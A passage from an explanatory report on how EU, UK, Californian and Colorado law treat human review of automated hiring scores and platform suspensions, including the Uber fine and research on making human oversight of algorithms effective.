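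The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. The lender could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to do so if producing the score did not count as a decision.

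The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If the firm's recruiters reject nearly everyone who scores below 0.5, a court might treat the scoring as the decision, even if a recruiter formally makes each rejection. But the Court did not define how much reliance is too much, and a recruiter who reads every file and usually agrees with a good model may not be relying on it at all. Responsibility is also less clear in hiring, because SCHUFA calculates scores as its own business, while a hiring vendor often handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf.

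In February 2025 the Court ruled that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The case concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

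### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a person makes the final decision. It classes software for hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring workers as high-risk. Software that does not materially influence decisions is exempt from this category unless it profiles people, which a model that scores applicants almost certainly does. The firm's model is therefore high-risk with either recruiter.

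Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 adds that employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to decide each case, so a recruiter on the loop, who can stop a batch of rejections, might be enough.

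These duties were due to apply to employment software from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission has also proposed relaxing Article 22 of the GDPR so that an employer could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

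Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on whether a recruiter's click counts as human involvement, although a separate directive requires a human to decide whether a platform terminates a worker's account. The European Data Protection Board, through which national regulators coordinate, plans an action on recruitment in 2027.

### The UK test

In February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Employers may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

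A decision counts as solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what the regulator expects of the person involved. They should assess the decision in time to affect it, have the discretion and authority to change it, and take into account the data and factors behind it. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The ICO updated this guidance in March 2026, but it was still a draft in June. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

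By these criteria, the two-second rejection is automated and the six-minute one is probably not. In the ICO's two workplace examples, a decision is solely automated if an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their pay for each shift. A person is meaningfully involved if a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

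Employers have to apply the criteria to each person separately, so spot checks are not enough. If the firm used the referral rule and sent recruiters only the applicants who score between 0.19 and 0.81, the recruiters might be meaningfully involved in every case they see, but the rejections below 0.19 would still be solely automated. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, so the manager who picks the 50 example employees is not meaningfully involved in any applicant's rejection. A review that happens only when an applicant complains comes too late to change how the law classifies the original decision.

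The ICO distinguishes a system that makes its own evaluation from one that only applies a rule a human has set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. Automatically rejecting anyone without a forklift licence might count as applying such a rule. The firm's five-item checklist is harder to classify, because people set all the weights but the software adds up facts about the applicant.

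### California's exception for hiring

California's regulations on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands what the output means and how to use it, considers it alongside anything else relevant to the case, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that review.

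The two-second recruiter does not meet the second condition, so the regulations would cover the rejection. The six-minute recruiter could meet all three, in which case the regulations would not cover that decision, even though the software is the same. Small employers may be exempt, because the regulations apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

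Covered businesses must normally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn them. But according to Zweifel-Keegan, this requirement does not apply to a hiring tool used solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The firm could therefore reject the Turkish applicant without human involvement, with no duty to offer an appeal.

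The firm would still have to tell applicants about the software before using it. If an applicant asked, it would have to explain how the software processed their data and how the output affected the decision. The firm could also find it hard to meet the condition that the tool must work, because it would have to show that resemblance to current staff predicts ability to do the job.

### Influence as the test in Colorado

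Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including decisions about employment and pay. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Software that meets this test is covered even if a human makes the final decision. The law has no minimum company size, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it also applies to nonprofits.

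On 19 November the state's attorney general adopted rules on how to show influence. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes their central presumption: a score, rank, classification or recommendation that software produces about someone materially influenced the result if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. Both recruiters saw the 0.46, so the presumption applies to both.

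The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, this can include evidence that the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output can also help.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it, and neither can the two-second recruiter. The six-minute recruiter has a good case if the firm can show what the recruiter read and why the applicant was unsuitable.

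If the firm cannot rebut the presumption, it has to notify applicants before using the software and write to those it rejects within 30 days, explaining the software's role. Rejected applicants can then ask the firm to correct false information and have a person reconsider the decision. The right to correction covers facts but not scores or predictions, so the Turkish applicant could have "no degree" corrected but could not demand a change to the 0.46. The correction would help only if someone then reconsidered the application.

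The Colorado General Assembly's law defines "meaningful human review" for that reconsideration in more detail than the other laws do. The employer must designate a trained reviewer with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider relevant and available primary evidence, such as the CV itself, and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. Staney reports that the adopted rules require the employer to confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and do not allow AI to assist.

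This review is available only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit the statute does not define. If all 9,800 rejected applicants asked for a six-minute review, the firm would need 980 hours and could plausibly object to the cost. That objection would be much weaker if only 2% asked.

The law may also fail to cover some tools that strongly influence decisions. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review without producing a score, recommendation or similar inference. If a language model summarised the Turkish applicant's CV and left out the degree, the recruiter might reject the applicant because of the summary. The tool could still fall outside the law because it didn't score the applicant.

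### Which rules bind employers now

Litigation makes it uncertain when Colorado's law can be enforced. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over a 2024 Colorado law that Senate Bill 26-189 later replaced, and the US Justice Department joined the case. According to the law firm Proskauer, a court order of 27 April 2026 prohibits enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules for the 2024 law or any law that replaces it.

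Law firms and journalists differ on how far the pause extends. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the law will not be enforced and that violations during the pause are protected from penalties and investigation. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. Colorado employers would therefore be unwise to ignore the law during the pause. Staney says the attorney general has adopted the rules, but they are not yet final.

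| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Two seconds on the score, then "reject" | Six minutes on the CV, then "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Automated, so unlawful without an exception | Probably not automated, unless the recruiter draws strongly on the score |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 under the Digital Omnibus | Oversight duties apply | Oversight duties apply |
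| UK: Articles 22A–22D | In force | Automated, but lawful with safeguards | Not automated, if the recruiter understands the system well enough |
| California | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Covered, but the hiring exception may remove the right to appeal | Not covered |
| Colorado | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement paused | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |

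### When nobody can explain the score

An employer can satisfy some of these tests without understanding the whole model. In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The firm could change "no degree" to "degree", run the tree ensemble again and report that the score would have passed 0.5. The model need not be interpretable, but someone has to think of changing that input. If the vendor claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the regulator or court must see the disputed information and weigh the vendor's interests against the applicant's.

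California's test is also fairly easy to meet, because the reviewer only has to know how to interpret and use the output. A recruiter could learn that a score of 0.46 measures resemblance to current staff without understanding the calculation.

The ICO may require more, since it expects reviewers to understand the system's logic. It also warns that profiling can be too complex for reviewers to fully explain or challenge. On a strict reading, the six-minute recruiter could not be meaningfully involved if the firm's model were a neural network that even its developers could not explain, however carefully the recruiter read the CV. A more workable reading is that recruiters must know what the model's developers trained it to predict, what information it lacks and where it tends to fail. The ICO's guidance does not make clear which reading is right.

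Colorado's law requires access to the principal factors behind an output, but not to source code or the model's weights. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the software's influence on a rejection would not comply. Attributing the rejection to the company's "internal standards" would be too vague. If a score was a principal reason, the rejection letter would have to state the score and identify the personal data behind it.

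Under that draft, the Turkish applicant might have received a letter that gave a score of 0.46 and listed the missing qualification as the main reason, and would have seen the mistake at once. But if the firm used a post-hoc method that wrongly identified work history as the main reason, the applicant would have no reason to mention the degree. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, warned employers that not knowing how their tools work would be no excuse. An employer could reasonably respond by choosing a checklist over a neural network, even if the law never requires an interpretable model.

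Opacity also makes it harder to show that a recruiter's judgement was independent. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explained that one standard proposed in August would treat an output as minor if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because of a two-year gap between jobs. If the model is a checklist, the hiring firm can see whether the gap also lowered the score. If the model is opaque, the firm may not know whether the recruiter considered something new or only repeated the model's reason.

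### What a token reviewer is worth

An employer can gain a lot by adding a person when human involvement takes a decision outside the rules altogether. Under the UK test, for example, a firm whose recruiters are meaningfully involved does not have to offer the safeguards for automated decisions. The firm could have its recruiters click on each rejection after two seconds instead of spending six minutes reviewing it. That would take about five and a half hours in total rather than 980, and the records would look the same, with a recruiter's name beside every rejection.

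The two-second review does not legally count as human involvement, but someone has to find out that it happened. The applicant cannot tell from a signed letter, and a regulator would have to examine how recruiters actually work. An employer may also wrongly believe that its reviews count, as the ICO's findings on British recruitment suggest. Whether or not the employer knows this, the applicant loses the right to challenge an automated decision without getting a real human one.

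In the UK, the firm could instead admit that the rejections are automated and offer the safeguards. If 2% of rejected applicants asked for a human to look at their case, the firm would spend about 20 hours on reviews, plus the cost of notices and explanations. That would take much less time than 980 hours and be much better for applicants than a token click. Employers in the EU have less room to do this because they first need an exception to Article 22, which gives them a stronger reason to claim that a person decided. The SCHUFA ruling weakens that incentive, since a score that recruiters draw on strongly can count as the decision even if they click to confirm it.

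Colorado's law also gives employers a reason to involve people, because an employer that rebuts the presumption avoids the duties for covered software. The employer, however, has to produce evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney, writes, "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." Another firm, Proskauer, advises employers to consider changing how they use their tools so that the tools do not materially influence decisions. An employer could do this properly, by having recruiters judge applicants on other evidence, or could improve its paperwork without changing how it uses the tools.

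Writing a one-minute note on each of 9,800 rejections would take the firm 163 hours, and hurried recruiters might paste the same sentence into every file. The firm might also overrule the model occasionally to show that it can, since a decision that differs from the model's output counts in its favour, but that would be poor evidence of careful review. Notes that mention specific facts from the CV would be more convincing, and a sample would be easy to check against the files. The ICO also tells employers to record how a person was involved, although the UK has no equivalent of Colorado's presumption.

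### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Business groups object that Colorado's law covers too much. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued in July that the law's threshold is far lower than California's and that differing state rules would make compliance harder. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) pointed out that coverage does not depend on how much independent judgement the software exercises. A checklist with weights that people chose could therefore be covered just like a neural network, unless the employer runs it in a spreadsheet that requires human analysis, which the law excludes.

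In October Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce raised a more basic objection to a later draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). The draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds would still trigger the presumption. On this argument, the rule would penalise accuracy and discourage human review.

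Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little. Suppose the firm's model is right 80% of the time, its recruiters are right 85% of the time without seeing the score, and their errors are unrelated. Both would be right in 68% of cases and both wrong in 3%, so they would agree 71% of the time even though neither influenced the other. But the presumption requires the employer to show how its recruiters decided, without by itself penalising anyone. The employer is much better placed to show this than a rejected applicant. An employer that keeps good records can do so, though a small one might find keeping them a burden.

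The Chamber also objected to the timetable. The attorney general's office had said that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted, but Crenshaw noted that this would not bind future enforcement and asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups shared the concern. The request has some force because the attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before the law takes effect, and employers cannot start training reviewers properly until they know what the reviewers will have to show.

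Crenshaw also thought the draft's requirements for human review were more prescriptive than the statute, and opposed giving rejected people their final scores because competitors or fraudsters might use them to work out how a model operates. That risk is real for some models, but a single applicant's score reveals little about a tree ensemble, and without the score the applicant may have trouble showing that anything went wrong.

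Civil-society groups thought the October draft was too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) welcomed the rules as a step forward. But along with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, it warned that employers and other users of the software could exploit some provisions to evade responsibility. The rebuttal could allow this, because a firm that wrongly concludes that its recruiters' reviews were independent may never send applicants the letters telling them about their rights.

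Applicants cannot sue under the new law, although existing discrimination law still applies. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees. That adds little staff time for checking whether recruiters across the state actually read the files.

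## Suspension and dismissal by software at Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 software had locked drivers out of their accounts without anyone at the company making the decision.

### From a flag to a blocked account

PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, describes a system that tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them, and acted on suspected fraud or ratings that were too low. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

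| | Suspected fraud | Low customer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| What went in | Data on driving behaviour | Passengers' ratings |
| What the software did, according to the AP | Deactivated the account temporarily | Deactivated it temporarily, or permanently if the ratings stayed low |
| Who decided, according to the AP | Nobody | Nobody |
| Uber's reply | Suspensions were usually brief, and a person reviewed any permanent deactivation | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

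Software can record that a route was longer than necessary, but its data may not show that the police had closed a road or that the passenger had asked to stop at a cash machine. It cannot observe whether a driver intended to complete a trip, so it can only infer this from what the driver did. Drivers could often have explained in one sentence, but nobody asked them before their income stopped.

Passengers gave the ratings, but each judged a single trip, and none decided that the driver should lose the work. The rule was simple enough for anyone to understand, so opacity doesn't explain why Uber's staff didn't check these cases.

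The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts without warning: "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. A driver who is told only that their account is closed doesn't know whether the reason was a detour, a rating or a software mistake, and so can't tell what to dispute.

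### The complaint and the fine

The case began when 171 French drivers took their complaints to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. In 2020 the Ligue complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

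The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* names two legal grounds: Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, and Article 13, which requires a company to tell people how it uses their data. The Board adds that Uber has stopped the violations.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That is about 6.5 million euros per driver, but the calculation leaves out other years and drivers the software suspended temporarily. PPC Land notes that the AP has not published a total. The AP based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The fine is a little under half the legal maximum of 4% of turnover, or 1.78 billion euros.

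At an hour per case, one person could have reviewed all 126 cases in just over three weeks, which also weakens any argument that human review would have cost too much.

Uber and the AP disagree about whether software made those decisions. According to Sterling, Uber said it had never automated permanent deactivations, but Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it no longer automated them, which would imply that it once did. The regulators' summaries do not describe the evidence on this point, and a court may have to settle the disagreement.

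Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October the European Data Protection Board reported no final judgment. The same French complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023 and 290 million in 2024, and Uber is contesting both. Courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by May 2026, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land. Drivers may also seek compensation, since the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action.

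### When a person only confirms the dismissal

Uber's defence relies partly on human review, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined in an earlier dispute. On 4 April 2023, the court ruled on three cases brought for drivers by Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, four drivers challenged their dismissal by Uber, six sought data from Uber, and three sought data from Ola, another ride-hailing company.

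Uber told the four drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber called these decisions final and ruled out reactivation. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, so software alone had not decided them.

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber did not convince the court that the review by its risk team in Kraków was more than a symbolic act. Nobody had contacted the drivers personally, and Uber gave no figures on what happened to drivers after temporary blocks. Such figures could at least have shown whether its staff were willing to disagree with the software.

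In the Ola case, drivers wanted information about the company's "fraud probability score", its earnings profiles and the way it allocated rides. WageIndicator lists among the legal questions whether these were decisions that significantly affected the drivers. The court found that calculating the fraud scores and assigning rides both counted as automated decisions. It treated a score as a decision in its own right, whereas in Uber's dismissal case it had examined whether human approval was meaningful. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of SCHUFA's credit scores eight months after the Ola ruling.

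The rulings entitled drivers to an explanation they could use. The ADCU, the British union many of the drivers belonged to, says Uber had to disclose the factors behind its dismissal decisions and roughly how much each one counted. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still not complied for two of the drivers, and the penalties came to 584,000 euros.

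The AP found no human involvement in the decisions it examined, and the Amsterdam court found only nominal involvement, though a driver would have noticed little difference. Uber now says that its policies include human review. The four dismissals show why that assurance needs evidence, although they do not establish how Uber reviewed other drivers.

### A temporary hold and a final dismissal

The best argument for automatic suspension is speed. If a driver is inflating fares, more passengers overpay while the case waits for a reviewer. Software can stop this at once, and a person can restore the account later if the suspicion was wrong.

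Whether suspending drivers on suspicion is worthwhile depends on how often the suspicion is wrong. Suppose drivers earn 120 euros a day, and a dishonest one overcharges passengers by 60 euros a day. The software flags 100 drivers, half of whom are innocent. Suspending all of them prevents 3,000 euros of overcharging per day but costs the innocent drivers 6,000. With these figures, the suspensions do more good than harm only if fewer than a third of the flagged drivers are innocent. If the flags were for something dangerous, such as a stranger driving on a stolen account, suspension could be justified even if most of them were wrong.

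A figure of half may be plausible. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey did not cover Uber's European drivers, and it relied on workers' own accounts. It may also understate the problem, because some workers who were never cleared may have been innocent.

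Both losses grow each day, so a longer hold increases the amount at stake without changing which loss is larger. An innocent driver who is back at work after an hour loses about 15 euros. After ten working days, the loss is 1,200 euros. Reopening the account doesn't recover that money, so a hold is fully reversible only if the company also makes up the lost income. Uber stated that its suspensions were "usually" brief, but a driver whose suspension lasted longer could still lose substantial income.

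The need to act quickly doesn't justify automating a final dismissal, because putting the account on hold already protects passengers from further overcharging and gives the company time to hear the driver's explanation. Low ratings are seldom urgent, since they build up over many trips. A sudden run of complaints about dangerous driving might be an exception, but that would justify a quick hold rather than an automatic dismissal.

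A suspension without an end date, or one that staff always turn into a dismissal, is in effect a delayed automated dismissal. A platform could make each suspension expire after, say, 24 hours unless someone has reviewed the evidence and decided to extend it. For suspected detours, it could also withhold only the disputed part of the fare. That would protect the passenger, and an innocent driver would lose a few euros instead of a day's work.

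### What the Platform Work Directive requires

EU law on platform work now goes further than Article 22. Article 10(5) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22, it has no exception for contracts or consent.

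The rule also applies to temporary holds. In the preamble, the European Union defines restricting an account as any limit on someone's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments, so an automatic fraud suspension would break the rule even if it lasted an hour. A platform that wants to act immediately would need staff on duty to make the decision. In the example above, if a review costs 20 euros, reviewing all 100 flagged drivers would cost 2,000 euros, a third of what the innocent drivers would lose in a day.

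The directive makes no exception for cases where a driver may be dangerous and even a ten-minute wait for a reviewer could matter. It could have allowed short automatic holds, with a deadline for human review and compensation for mistakes, but platforms might then have classified many ordinary disputes as emergencies.

Article 10(5) applies to self-employed people as well as employees. That matters for Uber drivers because Eurofound reports that in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all of them as employees.

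Further rules address what drivers hear and whom they can ask:

- The platform must give written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect.
- It must provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons.
- If the worker requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it cannot be corrected.

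The last two deadlines can fall in the wrong order. If a driver requests a review three days after a suspension, the platform has until day 17 to reply but must correct any infringement by day 14. The four rules exclude self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, which has its own provisions on review. They still have the right to a human decision under Article 10(5).

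The directive does not define how carefully the human must decide. A clerk in Kraków who approved every suspension after two seconds would arguably satisfy the wording of Article 10(5), although courts could apply the Amsterdam court's reasoning and disregard symbolic approval. Article 10(2) offers some protection against this by requiring enough staff to oversee automated decisions, with the competence and authority to override them. It also protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so, since reviewers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to reinstate many drivers. Data protection authorities can fine platforms up to the GDPR maximum for breaking these rules.

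### Four countries by the deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to bring into force by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

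On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany 34 million euros in 2025 for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive. But more laws may not bring better protection. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

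Until a country passes a law to implement the directive, drivers there generally cannot rely on it in a dispute with a private company. Their main protection against automated suspension is still Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Commission has proposed to relax. Only four countries met the deadline. France, where the 171 drivers complained, and the Netherlands, whose regulator fined Uber, both missed it.

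## Choosing and testing a level of involvement

The Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on dismissals but does not specify how carefully they must do so. Most employers have to decide even more about human involvement themselves. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the level of involvement, some based on the decision or the model and others on the reviewer.

### Starting from the risk

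*Beyond aversion*, by Strohmeier, Becker and Scheer-Weller, builds on a framework for personnel management that Bankins published in 2021. Bankins rates the data and technology on the scope for bias, the chance that someone will reuse the data for another purpose, how personal the data are, and how well people can explain the output. Bankins also rates the task on how much harm a mistake can do, how complex the decision is, and whether it needs a human touch. The more of these features give cause for concern, the more control people should keep. The levels range from software acting alone to meaningful human control, which requires someone who understands how the system works and can answer for it.

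An app that reminds office staff to stand up can run without supervision. But a person should approve any new use of its data, because records of how long people sit could easily end up in a performance review. Assessing performance needs much closer human control, since it is complex and a mistake can hurt someone's career.

The framework is a sensible way to find risky uses, but it assumes that more control reduces the risk. Bankins counts opacity as a reason for more human control, but opacity also makes that control less effective. If a recruiter cannot tell whether an output of 0.46 is right or wrong, requiring their signature will not help them catch more mistakes. Bankins recognises automation bias and algorithm aversion, and recommends guidance for the people involved, but includes no step for measuring how well they review.

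Strohmeier and colleagues set nine minimum requirements for algorithmic decisions about personnel:

- **Method:** the data are correct, the model is accurate, and the patterns it uses have a sound explanation.
- **Management:** the system addresses a real decision, its decisions are good enough, and the results justify the cost.
- **Ethics:** the system does not discriminate, people can understand it, and someone can justify and correct its decisions.

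A system that fails any of these is unsuitable, whether or not a person is in the loop, so the firm could not make up for a discriminatory model by adding a reviewer. But the model does not have to be perfect. Strohmeier and colleagues would compare it with the best available alternative, usually human judgement, and they note that critics often hold algorithms to standards that nobody applies to people.

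A review examined 126 designs for personnel decisions that researchers had published since 2015. The designs included 48 concepts, 66 trained models and 12 applications, so they show what researchers test rather than what employers use. About two thirds of the publications tested accuracy on a representative sample of cases, but none evaluated accountability. Twenty-seven had plain ethical problems, such as using age, gender or religion to select applicants. An employer that buys a tool based on such research should not assume that anyone has checked whether a reviewer can correct it.

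### Starting from the reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's oversight as effective when they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, can pay attention and act on their own decisions, and want to do the job properly. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides lacked the power to change the outcome. A recruiter with thirty seconds per file probably doesn't know enough about each case, and one who has just read 200 files may no longer be able to pay attention.

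The fourth condition can fail even with a conscientious reviewer. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict. The firm could avoid this by assigning the duties to different people.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. This supports the earlier objection to blaming a recruiter who had no real chance to find an error. Reviewers seem to take a similar view. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash.

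The four conditions are better than a risk rating for finding out why a review fails. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much time or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. An employer can only find out by testing its reviewers.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that most reviewers would pass such a test. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, of which 20 restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input.

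Green argues that human oversight gives little protection, because most experiments show that people are bad at telling an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. Green also argues that the promise of oversight still reassures people, which lets governments adopt tools that they should have fixed or rejected. When something goes wrong, the operator gets the blame. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, despite having admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

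The warehouse firm could make the same mistake by keeping a model that misreads foreign degrees and relying on recruiters to catch the errors. Green would have the firm fix the model or stop using it.

Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it, by testing the arrangement first on laypeople and then on practitioners. The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the plan. How much the algorithm should do depends on two questions:

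| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |

Green wrote about governments, and a private employer has no electorate. Workers' representatives could do part of what an electorate does by examining the evidence before the firm uses a model.

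The main reply to Green is that an institution also needs people who can stop individual wrong decisions. Suppose the firm tests its model thoroughly, finds that it reads 96% of qualifications correctly, and approves it. The model will still misread 400 out of 10,000, and someone has to be able to correct them. People sometimes do this well. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified a system's errors. Green also mentions an evaluation of an algorithm that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child neglect, in which staff overrode many of its mistakes.

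Green does not propose to abolish human review, so the disagreement is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. Reviewers have often failed in experiments, so it seems right that an employer should have to show that its review works. The warning about legitimacy applies even when reviewers are good. If a firm should not judge warehouse staff by their facial expressions at all, a careful recruiter who corrects the scores only makes the practice look more respectable.

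### Judging the case first

Hiding a score until reviewers have recorded their own view is one way to keep it from influencing them. Green reports that this can improve decisions made with an algorithm. Sterz and colleagues report that making people take time to think before deciding partly counters the score's influence, although people then like the system less. In a 2021 experiment by Langer and colleagues on choosing applicants, people who got an automated ranking only after looking at the candidates were more satisfied with their decisions than people who got it at the start. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate.

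People who have made up their minds may also be reluctant to change them. Barot therefore expects the method to help mainly when the reviewer's opinion is not yet firm. If a second person settles disagreements between the reviewer and the model, that person should ideally not know which answer came from which.

The main drawback is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to read the whole file. If the reviewer read the files of all 10,000 applicants, the model would save no time, but reading the 600 at the top of the ranking would take only 60 hours.

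### Warning reviewers

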